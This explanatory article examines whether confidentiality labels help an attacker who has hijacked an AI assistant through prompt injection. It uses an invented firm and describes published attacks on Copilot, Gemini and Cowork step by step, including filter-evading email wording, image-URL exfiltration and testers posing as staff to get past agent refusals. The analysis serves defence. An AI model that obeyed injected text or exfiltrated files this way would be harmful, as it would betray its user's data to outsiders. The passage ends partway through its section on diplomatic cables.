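# How confidentiality labels can help an attacker who has hijacked an AI assistant

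## What is a confidentiality label, and what does an AI assistant see of it?

A confidentiality label is a mark on a document, message or record that shows how confidential it is. Software makers usually call it a sensitivity label. Labelling is much older than office software, and the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27002, the international guidance on information security, still lists rubber stamps as a labelling technique, along with headers, footers, watermarks and metadata.

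An organisation classifies its information by how much harm disclosure would do, and the label records the result. The standard gives an example with four levels, ranging from information whose disclosure causes no harm to information whose disclosure could put the organisation's survival at risk. The label makes that judgement available to software and to people who took no part in making it.

AI assistants now read labelled files too. An assistant is a language model connected to tools that let it search, read, write or send. When it acts over several steps, people call it an agent. An assistant comes across labels whenever it searches a firm's files, but how much of a label it sees depends on the label's form.

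### An invented firm

In this invented example, Tarnbeck Pumps makes industrial pumps, employs three hundred people and is quietly preparing to buy a competitor. Its finance manager, Joan Pettifer, has an AI assistant that can search the files she is allowed to open, read her inbox and send email from her account. The example uses five of the firm's files.

| File | What it holds | Label | Can Joan open it? |
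|---|---|---|---|
| Offer terms.docx | The highest price Tarnbeck will pay for the competitor | Highly Confidential | Yes |
| Salary review.xlsx | Every employee's pay | Confidential | Yes |
| Bank call notes.docx | Joan's notes of a call with the bank, including that same highest price | None | Yes |
| Canteen rota.docx | Who serves lunch on which day | General | Yes |
| Board minutes.docx | Minutes of the last board meeting | Highly Confidential | No |

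Joan never got round to labelling her notes of the bank call, although they contain the number Tarnbeck most wants to keep to itself.

The label names come from Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels*, which gives Personal, Public, General, Confidential and Highly Confidential as examples that each organisation can change. An administrator ranks the labels so that software can identify the more restrictive of any two. A file can carry only one label from its own organisation.

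### Words, metadata and rules

The label on Offer terms.docx takes three forms at once. One is the visible words that anyone who opens the file sees, in a header that reads "Highly Confidential" and a watermark behind the text. An author gets much the same effect by typing "Confidential" into a title or first line. Such words protect a file only if its readers heed them.

The file also carries metadata, which is data about the file stored inside it. Microsoft's developer documentation describes this metadata as a list of paired entries that hold the label's identifier and internal name, the organisation's account with Microsoft and the date of labelling. One entry shows whether a person chose the label or software applied it automatically or by default. Emails carry the same list in a message header. The metadata is deliberately left in clear text so that other companies' products can read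 the label and apply their own protections. For example, Google Cloud's *Create a custom metadata label detector* explains how to set Google's scanning service to look for Microsoft's labels.

Finally, the label can switch on a rule that software enforces. On Offer terms.docx, the label turns on encryption, so only Joan, five directors and the firm's outside lawyer can open the file or any copy of it. This is an example of access control, which means software-enforced rules about who or what may open a resource. Data loss prevention (DLP) software enforces rules about where data may go. It inspects data in use or in transit and blocks or reports forbidden movements, such as an email that takes a Highly Confidential attachment out of the firm. It often recognises such an attachment by the label's entry in the metadata.

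A label does not have to turn on any rule. Microsoft lets an organisation label files without any protection settings, just to map where its sensitive data is. Salary review.xlsx, for example, has a header and metadata but no encryption, so its safety depends on its folder's permissions and on the discretion of the people who can open that folder.

The US government's catalogue of security controls uses "marking" for what humans can read and "labeling" for attributes that a system attaches to its internal data so that software can enforce policy (entry reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-16*). Office products call both "labels", and in ordinary speech the word can mean either.

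The distinction still matters because a file's metadata, visible markings and encryption may not match. When an automatic policy labels a file in Microsoft's online storage, it writes the metadata and applies any encryption but inserts no header or watermark, according to Microsoft's *Manage sensitivity labels in Office apps*. If such a policy had labelled Offer terms.docx, someone reading a printout would see no warning on the page. A user can also encrypt a document by hand but leave it labelled General, so that the label understates the protection.

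### What each reader sees

Suppose Joan sends Offer terms.docx to the outside lawyer. Four readers now have some view of its label.

| Reader | Visible words | Metadata | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | Header and watermark | The label's name, in her Office app and in the file library | The file opens, because the rule admits her |
| Search index | The title, and whatever text the service can process | The label's identifier, which works as a search filter | Results leave out files the searcher cannot open |
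| Model | Any such words in the passages it receives | Name, explanatory note and rank, if the assistant's software passes them on | Only the effect: passages arrive or they don't |
| Outside lawyer | Header and watermark | No label name in Office, though the entries remain in the file | A bar describing who may view the file and with what rights |

The designers intended labels to be seen the way Joan sees them. She can see the label without opening the file, because Microsoft shows it in a column of the file library. An administrator can restrict which staff may apply "Highly Confidential", but everyone in the organisation can see the name on content that carries it.

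The search index, the catalogue that lets a search run without opening every file, stores the label's identifier, so a user can search for all files with a given label. When this feature was new, Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Find SharePoint Files with a Sensitivity Label* (2020) described it as useful mainly to administrators and the curious, because a searcher had to enter a long identifier that few people would know. The results include only files the searcher can already open, so Joan could list every Highly Confidential document she has access to, but Board minutes.docx would not appear.

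The software around a model determines how much of a label reaches it. Microsoft sells a retrieval service that developers can use to supply an assistant with passages from a firm's files, drawing on the same index as its own assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Microsoft's *Retrieve grounding data*, each result can include the label's name, its numerical rank and the explanatory note that an administrator wrote for staff. The note in Microsoft's sample begins "Data is classified as Confidential but is NOT PROTECTED" and explains that approved business partners need access. Such a note is meant to help staff choose the right label, but it also shows anyone else who can read it how the data is protected. Microsoft advises developers to send the model every passage the service returns, but the developer's code determines whether the label is sent too.

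Microsoft says that Copilot does not recognise labels that protect Teams meetings and chats, and that items do not take on the label of the site or team that holds them. If Joan's finance team has a channel labelled Confidential, a summary of its messages will show no label. Copilot Chat also does not recognise labels on data that comes in through connections to outside services. The absence of a label in an assistant's output is therefore poor evidence that nobody considered the material sensitive.

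Office shows a label's name only to people in the organisation that applied it, so the lawyer's status bar shows nothing from Tarnbeck. This keeps the display tidy when two organisations use different schemes, but it does not make the label secret. The header and watermark are part of the page and stay there until somebody deletes them. The metadata also stays in the file, where other software can read it.

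### Labels on what the assistant writes

The text an assistant writes may repeat secrets from the documents it has read. Microsoft addresses this with label inheritance, in which Copilot gives a document it drafts from labelled sources the highest-ranking label among them. In an example from Microsoft, a proposal that draws on a Highly Confidential financial analysis and a Confidential brief is labelled Highly Confidential. The inherited label replaces a lower one, even one that a person chose by hand, but not a higher one. If Copilot cannot apply the label, perhaps because the user lacks the right to change it, Copilot does not add the text.

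That page limits inheritance to Copilot in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook. Collab365's *Copilot-generated files now inherit sensitivity labels* (2026) reports that Microsoft's release notes of 1 July extended it to files that Copilot generates. Labels do not apply directly to chat prompts or responses, according to Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels*, but Copilot Chat does show the user the highest label among the items it drew on.

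If a summary of Offer terms.docx doesn't inherit the file's label, it can pass a DLP check that would have stopped the original. Microsoft's *Define Sensitivity Label Inheritance Requirements for AI Outputs* warns that both careless users and attackers can exploit this, and Microsoft's *Manage Sensitivity Labels for Agent Embedded File Content* calls an agent that loses labels on the way a "label-stripping mechanism". Inheritance also doesn't help when the source has no label. If Joan asks for a briefing based only on her unlabelled notes of the bank call, the briefing contains the highest price but has no label.

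### When the assistant follows someone else

A stranger now emails Joan. The message looks like a supplier's question about an invoice, but it includes an instruction for the assistant to send material about the purchase to an outside address. When Joan asks the assistant to summarise her morning's mail, it reads this message along with the rest.

Prompt injection is text in a web page, email, link or file that a model treats as an instruction although no authorised person gave it. The software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term, explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that everything a model reads ends up in one sequence of tokens, the small units of text that models process. Models cannot reliably tell from that sequence whose instructions to follow. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft*, gives the same explanation for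 an attack on the assistant in Notion, a note-taking product, where the hostile text was in a PDF in white letters on a white background. Injection does not succeed every time, but Willison objects to filters that catch 95% of attempts because an attacker can keep rephrasing.

If the injection works, Joan has a hijacked assistant, one that follows an attacker's instructions while using its legitimate user's permissions. The attacker doesn't need her password and never logs in. Tarnbeck's systems receive a request from Joan's assistant, under her sign-in, for a file she is allowed to open. Microsoft's retrieval service works only with delegated permissions, which are the rights of a signed-in user. This is a sensible safeguard in everyday use, and it still keeps the attacker out of Board minutes.docx, which Joan can't open. But the attacker can reach Offer terms.docx, because Joan can open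 it. Access control has worked as designed, since it checks whose permissions a request uses and can't detect that an attacker prompted it.

Encryption gives only limited protection. Before Copilot uses text from an encrypted file, it checks whether the user has the right to copy from it. If Joan could view Offer terms.docx but not copy from it, Copilot would give her a link to the file but no summary. Tarnbeck could use that setting. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Primer* describes another option, a DLP policy that keeps files with a chosen label out of Copilot's answers. But Joan needs Copilot's help with the offer, so Tarnbeck has granted her the right to copy. Once Copilot has copied the price into an unprotected email, the file's encryption does not protect that copy.

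The last step of the theft is exfiltration, which means moving data to a place the attacker can read. Willison reduces the whole danger to three conditions, which he calls the lethal trifecta:

- The assistant has access to private data.
- It is exposed to untrusted content, any text or image through which an attacker's words can reach the model.
- It can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

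Joan's assistant meets all three conditions with two ordinary tools, file search and email, and her inbox alone supplies the untrusted content. This kind of theft fails if any one condition is removed. Willison thinks the easiest to remove is generally the route by which data gets out, and vendors have mostly responded to reported attacks by blocking that route. This is harder than it sounds, because fetching a web page or loading an image can send data out just as an email can. Willison's collection of cases, *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, continues well into 2026. In May he described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork that let the agent send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. Opening one of those messages could leak data to an outsider. In July a researcher got Anthropic's Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer despite restrictions on which web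 addresses it could visit. Anthropic has since fixed that flaw.

A hijacked assistant could take Joan's unlabelled notes of the bank call as easily as Offer terms.docx, if it knew to look for them. Labels make the search easier because someone at Tarnbeck who knows the business has already marked the files that matter most. ISO/IEC 27002 notes this drawback in its guidance on labelling: "Classified assets can be easier to identify by malicious actors for potential misuse." Tarnbeck wrote "Highly Confidential" for its staff and its protective software, but anyone who can read the label can use it, including a stranger whose email is directing the assistant.

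## Do data thieves use labels to choose what to take?

Some thieves search for the words that appear on labels, and security researchers have recovered their search terms. These thieves got in by ordinary means rather than by hijacking an AI assistant, but they faced much the same difficulty as the stranger who emailed Joan, because they had thousands of files to choose from and knew little about the business. The search terms show what the thieves hoped to find, but rarely whether the label words led them to more valuable files.

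### Sidoh's keywords

The most closely studied case is Sidoh, a program that copies files from an infected computer to a server its operators control. Some researchers call it Ryuk Stealer because it appears to borrow code from Ryuk, a program that encrypts victims' files for ransom. *Sidoh* (2021), an analysis of the code by the security company CrowdStrike, attributes the program to Wizard Spider, a criminal group based in Russia, and dates the known builds from June 2019 to January 2020.

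Sidoh carried two lists of keywords, which included "private", "confident", "Clearance" and "NATO", along with words from crime, finance and the armed forces, such as "bribery", "IBAN" and "submarine". "Confident" was presumably meant to match "confidential", since Sidoh looked for each keyword anywhere in a name.

The keywords did less of the choosing than one might expect. In the newer variant, from January 2020, selection worked like this:

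1. Sidoh skipped any file larger than 50 MB, along with certain folders and file types, many of which belong to Windows or to installed programs.
2. It tried to upload every Word, Excel, PDF and C++ source file, whatever the name, and also wallet.dat, the file in which some cryptocurrency software keeps a user's keys.
3. It compared the names of all other files with the first keyword list and tried to upload any file whose name contained one of the words.
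4. If three attempts to reach the server failed, it checked the name or contents of a Word, Excel, PDF or C++ file against the second keyword list. A match earned the file three more attempts, with random pauses of up to about two minutes. If those failed too, Sidoh dropped the file and moved on.

Sidoh's retry rule suggests that labels are more useful to thieves who can take only a little data. While the connection worked, a confidentiality word in a document's name made no difference. Once each further attempt could take minutes, the operators wanted Sidoh to spend that time on files with promising words.

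Suppose Sidoh had infected Joan's computer, which held Tarnbeck's files. With a working connection, it would have uploaded Offer terms.docx, Salary review.xlsx, the notes of the bank call and even the canteen rota, because all four are Word or Excel files. The thieves could not have opened the encrypted Offer terms.docx, but they could have read the same price in Joan's notes.

Sidoh would also have missed most of Tarnbeck's labels. It was most likely to detect a label typed into a file name, and none of the file names contains "confidential". The newer variant apparently searched Word files without unpacking them. Modern Word files are compressed, so such a search is unlikely to find the words on the page. The early builds did unpack Word files, but they read only the main text, and Word stores headers and watermarks elsewhere in the file.

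The lists look careless. The first contains "treasonrestricted", two words run together, which would not have matched a file with only "restricted" in its name, although the second list has "restricted" as a separate entry. The first list has both "secret" and "Secret", which suggests that matching was case-sensitive, but it has "confident" only in lower case, so it might have missed a file called "Confidential". The entry "war" would also have matched "warehouse".

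The first list also includes "unclassified", a marking for government papers that are not secret. A thief who wanted only secrets would have left it out. Perhaps the operators reasoned that an office that stamps papers "unclassified" also handles classified ones. Or perhaps, as CrowdStrike suspects of the lists in general, somebody typed the list in a hurry and never checked it.

Reports of the earlier variant describe a stricter test. Sheridan (2019), in *Malware Linked to Ryuk Targets Financial & Military Data*, wrote that the program compared the name of each Word or Excel file with 77 strings, including "classified" and "secret", and uploaded the matches. According to Trend Micro's *Information-Stealing Malware with Connections to Ryuk Targets Government, Military, and Financial Files*, it also looked for nine first names, such as Emma and Liam, which researchers traced to a US list of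 popular baby names. If these reports are right, the program at first took only files that matched a keyword, and later versions mostly used keywords to decide when to try harder. However, CrowdStrike reports that the early builds also uploaded some file types automatically. If the operators did loosen the test, they presumably preferred taking every ordinary document to relying on file names.

How much data Sidoh stole is unknown. CrowdStrike had not seen it on any customer's systems and could not tell whether its operators were spying, gathering material for extortion or running a trial. One upload folder was named "military2", which is consistent with an interest in military files but does not show what was uploaded there.

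### Queries that pair a marking with a subject

CrowdStrike points out that some of Sidoh's keywords resemble searches run through GameOver Zeus, a program that criminals used from 2011 to 2014, mainly to rob bank accounts. Sandee (2015), an investigator at the Dutch security company Fox-IT, published many of those searches in *GameOver ZeuS*. Sandee estimated that the group behind the program stole about 100 million dollars or more, but found that somebody had also used a few of its networks of infected computers to spy on targets in Georgia, Turkey and Ukraine. Sandee thought it quite likely that Evgeniy Bogachev, the program's author and one of the group's two leaders, was involved in the spying.

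Most of the Turkish queries from 2013 combine two terms. Often one is a secrecy marking, such as the Turkish for "secret", "top secret" or "for official use", and the other is a subject, such as the police directorate, the national intelligence organisation or arms deliveries. Others pair two subjects, such as Russian mercenaries and Syria. Slightly over half the Turkish queries contain a term for secrecy. *Gameover Zeus* (Sandee, Werner and Peterson, 2015) gives "russia secret" as an example for Georgia. The Ukrainian list includes "top secret" with no subject, and Engadget's *Russia used a cybercriminal's botnet for a spying campaign* relays a New York Times report of English searches for "top secret" and "Department of Defense".

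Pairing a marking with a subject term makes sense because, in a ministry, a search for "secret" alone may return thousands of files, and a search for "mercenaries" alone may return press cuttings. A marking is most useful to someone who already knows which subject to look for.

It is less clear how well these queries worked, because Sandee's evidence shows what the operators searched for but not what they found. Several queries use a Turkish word that means "secretly", an adverb that would not be used to mark a document. In a few others, the operators searched for material that is "not secret", much like the "unclassified" on Sidoh's list.

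### A gang's all-purpose list

By 2023 at least one ransomware gang had included label words in a much longer list of search terms. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered a script that the Vice Society gang had used to copy files automatically from a victim's network. The script compared folder names with hundreds of words and fragments. These include "confid", "secret", "restrict", "Internal" and the German "geheim" (secret), but many more concern money, staff, health or identity, such as "payroll", "patient" and "passport".

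When a folder's name matched, the script took the files in it that were larger than 10 KB, apart from a long list of excluded types. Files in other folders could still be taken if their own names matched. The exclusions included PowerPoint files, so the script would not have taken a board presentation from a folder called "Confidential". The script also matched fragments as broad as "form", "list" and "with", so the label words can have made only a small difference to what it took.

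The script's list also contains "unclassified" and the unusual spelling "compromate", both of which appear in Sidoh. Perhaps one gang copied from the other, or both copied from somewhere else. If so, a label word on a thief's list is weaker evidence that the thief chose it deliberately.

### Typing "confidential" into a search box

The most recent evidence, and the closest to what a hijacked assistant might do, comes from thieves who searched by hand. Early in 2026 Google's security researchers described thieves who phone employees, pose as IT staff and talk them into giving up their sign-in details. The thieves, who use the name ShinyHunters or imitate the group that does, then enter the company's cloud services as the employee. ITPro's *Google issues warning over ShinyHunters-branded vishing campaigns* quotes the researchers' finding that in some cases the thieves searched for documents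 containing "poc", "confidential", "internal", "proposal", "salesforce" and "vpn". An attacker could ask an assistant to run the same search, but these thieves used the service's built-in search.

Two of the six terms, "confidential" and "internal", are common label names. "Poc" usually stands for proof of concept, Salesforce is a widely used customer database, and a VPN is an encrypted connection that staff use to reach a company's network from outside. The thieves were looking for labels as well as business plans and ways into other systems.

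Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026), from Google's incident-response business, uses the same six terms in a rule to detect intruders in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service. The rationale is that ordinary "users will search for project or task specific strings rather than general labels". Joan would type the competitor's name or "offer terms" because she knows what she wants, while someone who types "confidential" probably doesn't. A decoy document, a fake file that raises an alarm when opened, also relies on intruders not knowing exactly what they want. The guidance's argument is based on several such searches from one account, but its sample rule raises an alert after just one. A firm whose staff write proposals all day would presumably get many false alarms.

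This is good evidence that thieves make such searches, but it doesn't show how much the searches gained them. Google's researchers thought the thieves' access was probably opportunistic and depended on what each hijacked account could open. An investigator could learn more from the search and download records that Mandiant's rules draw on. If the files taken after a search for "confidential" were more damaging than those taken after a search for "proposal", that would be a direct sign that the label had helped.

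An older study, *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Benko, Margolis and colleagues, 2014), did count search terms, although in personal email. It examined criminals who broke into Gmail accounts by hand. They spent three minutes on average deciding whether an account was worth exploiting, most commonly by searching it. "Wire transfer" made up 14.4% of the searches and "bank" 11.9%. No confidentiality marking appears among the leading terms, which is unsurprising because private mail seldom carries one. But 16% of the hijackers opened the Starred folder, where Gmail collects the messages that an account's owner has singled out. Those owners had already sorted some of their mail for the hijackers, much as Tarnbeck's staff sort files for an attacker when they label them.

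### Insiders with access to classified files

Employees who steal documents often already know where they are kept, and recent American cases show little sign that they search by marking. In January 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced charges against a Maryland man named Perez-Lugones. Prosecutors allege that from at least October 2025 he searched repositories of classified information without authorisation, and investigators found papers marked "SECRET" in his basement and in a lunch box in his car. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes the indictment as alleging that his messages with a reporter discussed the classification levels of certain documents. If true, this would not show that he used the markings to find them.

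Washington Examiner's *Pentagon leak* (2023) reports from the arrest affidavit that Jack Teixeira, the Air National Guardsman who leaked Pentagon documents online, searched for the keyword "leak" on the day the story broke. In any case, insiders of this kind are a poor test of what labels do in an ordinary firm, because the word "secret" does little to distinguish files in a database where every file is classified.

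### Valuable files that need no label

In 2026 Microsoft described an attacker it calls Storm-2949, which aimed to take as much sensitive data as possible from one organisation. Storm-2949 probably tricked IT staff and senior managers into approving password resets, then looked through their files in Microsoft's cloud storage. It concentrated on IT documents about VPN configuration and remote-access procedures, and Microsoft thinks it was looking for a way into the rest of the network. Microsoft does not describe it using confidentiality labels to choose files. At Tarnbeck the equivalent might be an instruction sheet for staff who work from home, labelled General or not labelled at all. An attacker could use the sheet to plan the next stage of a break-in, even though it would be of no use to a competitor.

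After that, Storm-2949 largely stopped choosing what to take. It once downloaded thousands of files in a single action, and it took data from every account it had compromised, probably because each could open different folders. Later, in four minutes, it got into dozens of entries in an online store of passwords and keys. Microsoft believes some of these gave it access to the organisation's main web application, which held the sensitive data the attacker had been after.

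Thieves who take files in bulk can sort them afterwards. In August 2025 a group used access tokens stolen from Salesloft, a sales software company, to copy large amounts of data from many firms' Salesforce systems. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Google found the thieves were searching the data for VPN passwords and keys to cloud services. A stolen document usually keeps its label, so thieves could also search their copies by label, without leaving a suspicious query in the victim's search logs. The Salesloft thieves were looking for credentials, though, and a working password is useful to a thief with or without a confidentiality label.

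## What does a label add for an attacker who has hijacked an assistant?

A label can save the attacker from guessing which files matter. This helps most when the assistant can search thousands of files but the attacker can get only a little data out. A theft through a hijacked assistant has five stages: the instruction arrives, the assistant searches, it ranks what it finds, it collects the material, and the data leaves. Labels are most likely to help with the search and the ranking.

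Nobody appears to have published a demonstration of a hijacked assistant selecting files by their labels. Researchers have shown hijacked assistants searching for sensitive words and picking out whatever seemed most sensitive, and Microsoft's documentation shows that software can filter files by label. From this evidence, it is a small step to infer that an attacker could combine the two.

Two attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot illustrate the stages, and Microsoft has fixed both. Researchers at the security company Aim found EchoLeak in January 2025, and one of them describes it in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). Researchers at Varonis, another security company, found SearchLeak, which Taler (2026) describes in *SearchLeak*. Microsoft assigned it a number in the public catalogue of software flaws, CVE-2026-42824, on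 4 June 2026, according to The Next Web.

Neither attack has a known victim. Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak affected no customers. In its notice *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, Thailand's computer emergency team (ThaiCERT) mentions no reports of anyone exploiting SearchLeak.

### The instruction arrives

EchoLeak began with an email from outside the organisation. The researchers worded its instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, which got them past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions. Copilot also had to retrieve the email when the victim asked it a question. The researchers therefore made the email long, with sections on everyday office subjects such as leave and the induction of new staff, so that a question about any of them could lead Copilot to retrieve it.

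In SearchLeak, the instruction was text in the address of a link to a genuine Microsoft page. The victim only had to click the link for Copilot's search function to treat that text as a request.

At this stage the attacker hasn't seen any files, so the label on a particular document doesn't help, but the common vocabulary of labels might. The stranger who emailed Joan may not know which competitor Tarnbeck wants to buy or what its staff call the project. Barradell-Johns (2026) leads a team at Pen Test Partners that organisations hire to attack their own systems. In *Exploiting Copilot AI for SharePoint*, he says it is hard to search a client's files without knowing its internal project names. Many firms use the word "Confidential", so the stranger could put it in an instruction while knowing almost nothing about Tarnbeck.

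### The assistant searches

EchoLeak drew on Copilot's context, the text the model is working from at that moment, so it did not need a search of its own. The context included the conversation so far, anything Copilot had fetched to answer the victim's question, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. If Joan had asked only about lunch, the context might not have included Offer terms.docx. The file's label would then have made no difference, because the model could not have chosen that file.

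With SearchLeak, the attacker could tell Copilot what to search for. In Taler's published example, Copilot looked for an email the victim had received and sent out its title. Stealing titles is useful because they often contain one-time security codes. Taler writes that the attack could also have reached files on earnings, salaries and planned acquisitions. In the example, the attacker did not mention a label or ask Copilot to rank anything by sensitivity.

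The closest published case to an attacker selecting data by its label is GeminiJack, an attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise. Researchers at Noma Security found it in June 2025 and published it that December, after Google had changed how the product handles retrieved files, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. The attacker shared a document, email or calendar invitation containing hidden instructions. When an employee made an ordinary search, Gemini retrieved the instructions and ran further searches for the attacker.

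Accounts differ on which search words the attack used. Ticong (2025), in *GeminiJack Zero-Click Flaw Exposed Millions of Users in Google Workspace AI*, writes that general terms like "confidential", "acquisition" or "salary" were enough to steer Gemini towards sensitive material. Paganini (2025), in *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration*, presents Noma's own list of steps, which gives "budget", "finance" and "acquisition" as examples. So "confidential" was at most one of several search words, and the others described what a file was about.

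Searching for the word "confidential" is also a crude way to find labelled files. It turns up every email with a standard confidentiality notice at the bottom, and it can miss a file whose label exists only as metadata.

Filtering by the label's identifier would avoid both problems. Microsoft's retrieval service can apply such a filter before a search runs, and it returns at most 25 results per request. Without the filter, the attacker gets the files that best match the question, some of which may be worthless. The filter could make all 25 results Highly Confidential files on the chosen subject.

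An outsider is unlikely to know the identifier, but the service includes it with each labelled result. The greater obstacle is that a hijacked assistant can use the filter only if its developer lets the model set one. Many assistants may send the service only a plain-language question.

The filter also accepts a file's author, title, folder and date of last change. An attacker interested in Tarnbeck's purchase might do just as well by asking for files the finance director edited last week. Some attackers also want things that nobody labels. SecurityWeek reports that researchers at the security company Zenity got ChatGPT to search a victim's Google Drive for API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach other programs.

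### It ranks what it finds

The EchoLeak researchers published the wording they used at this stage. They asked for "THE MOST sensitive" secret or personal information in Copilot's context and left the model to decide what that was, without naming a label. *EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), includes a request for "confidential project files", but only as an example of how such an email might read. Ravia's account contains no such phrase.

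A language model can tell without a label that a takeover price is more sensitive than a lunch rota. A label might still influence it if the word "Confidential" appeared in a passage, or if the assistant's software passed on the label's name. Ravia does not report whether either happened. Researchers could test for this influence with a fairly simple experiment, in which they hijack a test assistant twice with the same files and instruction but remove the labels the second time. If the assistant picked different files, the labels had influenced it.

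Search software already ranks results to some extent, but by relevance to the question. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Running Copilot Retrieval Searches with the Microsoft Graph PowerShell SDK* (2026) prints a result labelled Public whose passages score about 0.8 for relevance. The result was a good answer to a question about programming but would be useless to a thief. Microsoft says its service returns results in no particular order, so the developer's software or the model has to sort them. Either could use the label's numerical rank to sort them by sensitivity.

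A label is most informative to the attacker when a document's importance isn't clear from its text. Suppose Tarnbeck has two price lists, one on its website and one for next year. A model might find no important difference between them, but only next year's list is labelled Confidential. Whoever labelled it knew that the prices were still secret and had no reason to write that in the list.

Sorting by label can also mislead the attacker. Joan's notes of the bank call would come last, below the canteen rota, because they have no label. An attacker who wanted to know the highest price Tarnbeck will pay would do better to ask the assistant for that price than to sort documents by label.

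### It collects the material

Once the assistant has chosen a file, the file's label is of little further use to the attacker, and it may hinder the attack if it has turned on encryption.

The flaw in Copilot Cowork that Willison described in May 2026 shows how an attacker can collect valuable files without considering their sensitivity. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, by PromptArmor, the security company that demonstrated the attack, explains the method. The researchers hid five lines of instructions in a "skill", a file of reusable guidance that a user might find online and upload. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, the agent gathered download links for recently edited files, which included financial and personal data. The attack worked in all five trials.

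PromptArmor first let Cowork choose between two of Anthropic's models, then set it to use the more advanced one, Claude Opus 4.7. With that model, the agent searched more thoroughly and also took every document from the user's earlier Cowork sessions that week. The attack selected files by the date of their last edit, though it might have used a label instead. A label could also have protected the files, because an administrator can block downloads of everything with a chosen label. Staff can then open those files only in a browser.

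### The data leaves

In both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the stolen text left in the address of an image that the victim's browser loaded automatically. Microsoft allowed images only from approved sites, so the researchers routed the request through an approved Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address.

An image address can hold a title, a password or a price, but not a long report. If an attacker can take only one item that short, a reliable label would help them choose a valuable one.

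The Cowork attack could extract much more data, because a short download link gives access to a whole file. An attacker with enough links can take every recent file, so labels no longer affect what gets stolen.

### An intruder who signs in and asks

Someone who has stolen Joan's password can open Copilot as Joan and type questions without hijacking it. Copilot can reach the same files as in a hijacking, but the intruder sees the answers, can ask follow-up questions and can download whatever looks promising. A hijacker usually has to write one instruction in advance and learns only what the assistant sends out. Reprompt, an earlier Varonis attack, was one exception, because the attacker's server sent Copilot a series of further requests.

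The intruder also sees the labels that Microsoft displays to Joan in Copilot Chat. An intruder who asked about the bank could therefore see that Tarnbeck gives Offer terms.docx a higher confidentiality label than the other results, even without asking about labels.

Even so, descriptions of these intruders suggest that they need label words less than before. Varonis' *Your AI Assistant Is an Attacker's Favorite Recon Tool* (2026) says that intruders used to browse folders and search mailboxes for words like "password", "wire transfer" and "confidential". It argues that they can now ask Copilot for the latest financial reports or for documents that contain customers' payment details. None of its sample questions mentions a label. Varonis sells software that removes excessive permissions, so it has a commercial interest in emphasizing the danger, and the article gives no figure for how many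 intruders have changed their methods.

Barradell-Johns has done this on real engagements, using the agents that Microsoft attaches to SharePoint sites. In one example, his team asked an agent to list files that might still contain passwords or keys and to explain each choice. The agent returned a ranked list with reasons and did not need labels to do so. Agents sometimes refused requests that looked malicious, and the testers did better when they posed as staff trying to protect the organisation. When an agent read a file for them, their account did not appear in the file's list of recent viewers, although administrators have monitoring tools that record which files agents use.

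Office 365 for IT Pros' *Penetration Test Asks Questions About Copilot Access to SharePoint Online* replies that none of this is new. An attacker must first get into an account, and Copilot can then reach only what that account can reach. But it concedes that Copilot finds information faster than any earlier method. If a content search takes seconds, an intruder has less reason to settle for a rough guide like a label.

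Defenders seem to expect intruders to search mostly by content rather than by label. Elastic's *M365 SharePoint Search for Sensitive Content*, a rule for detecting suspicious searches, watches for 80 terms. They include "confidential", "internal" and "proprietary", but most of the others describe content, such as "payroll", "merger" and "firewall".

### How many more valuable files does a label yield?

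An assistant can always search by content, so a label helps the attacker only as much as it improves on a content search. In an invented example, a firm much larger than Tarnbeck has 50,000 files, 500 of which would be valuable to the attacker. Its staff have labelled 1,000 files, including 400 of the valuable ones. The attacker can remove 20 files before somebody notices.

| How the attacker chooses 20 files | Share of candidates that are valuable | Valuable files expected |
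|---|---|---|
| At random | 1% | 0.2 |
| By content search | 30% | 6 |
| By label, with 1,000 files labelled | 40% | 8 |
| By label, with 40,000 files labelled | About 1.2% | About 0.25 |

An attacker who uses the label steals forty times as many sensitive files as one who chooses at random, but only two more than one who searches the files' contents.

Even that advantage is easily lost. If the content search improved so that half its results were valuable, it would yield ten files, more than the label does. The label would also lose its advantage if staff labelled another 333 worthless files, because the valuable share of labelled files would then fall to 30%. The last row of the table shows a firm that labels nearly everything. Its 40,000 labelled files include 490 of the 500 valuable ones, but choosing among them is hardly better than choosing at random from all the firm's files.

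An attacker could also combine the two methods, which may be the more serious threat. Suppose the content search returns 100 files, 30 of them valuable, and the firm has labelled only 1,000 files. Across the firm, 80% of valuable files and about 1.2% of the others have a label. If the same proportions hold among the 100 results, 24 of the 30 valuable files and about one of the 70 others have a label. An attacker who took 20 of these labelled files would get about 19 valuable ones, 13 more than with the content search alone.

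That figure is close to a best case for the attacker because it assumes that errors in labelling and errors in search are unrelated. A dull memo that mentions an acquisition might well be both labelled and returned by the search. If the firm had labelled 40,000 files, the same calculation would give just under seven valuable files, a gain of less than one.

The label's value also depends on how many files the attacker can take. If they can take only one, choosing by label succeeds 40% of the time and searching by content succeeds 30% of the time. If they can take all 50,000, the label doesn't change which files they get.

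### Evidence from diplomatic cables

Measurements of what markings add to the text are hard to find. The closest come from Zainab, Khan and colleagues (2026), *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification*, a study of US diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks published. Officials had given each cable a classification, such as Unclassified, Confidential or Secret. The researchers wanted software that could tell sensitive cables from the rest by their content, so leftover markings in the text were a nuisance. These included letters such as "(S)" at the start of a paragraph, sentences stating a cable's classification, and notices about distribution.

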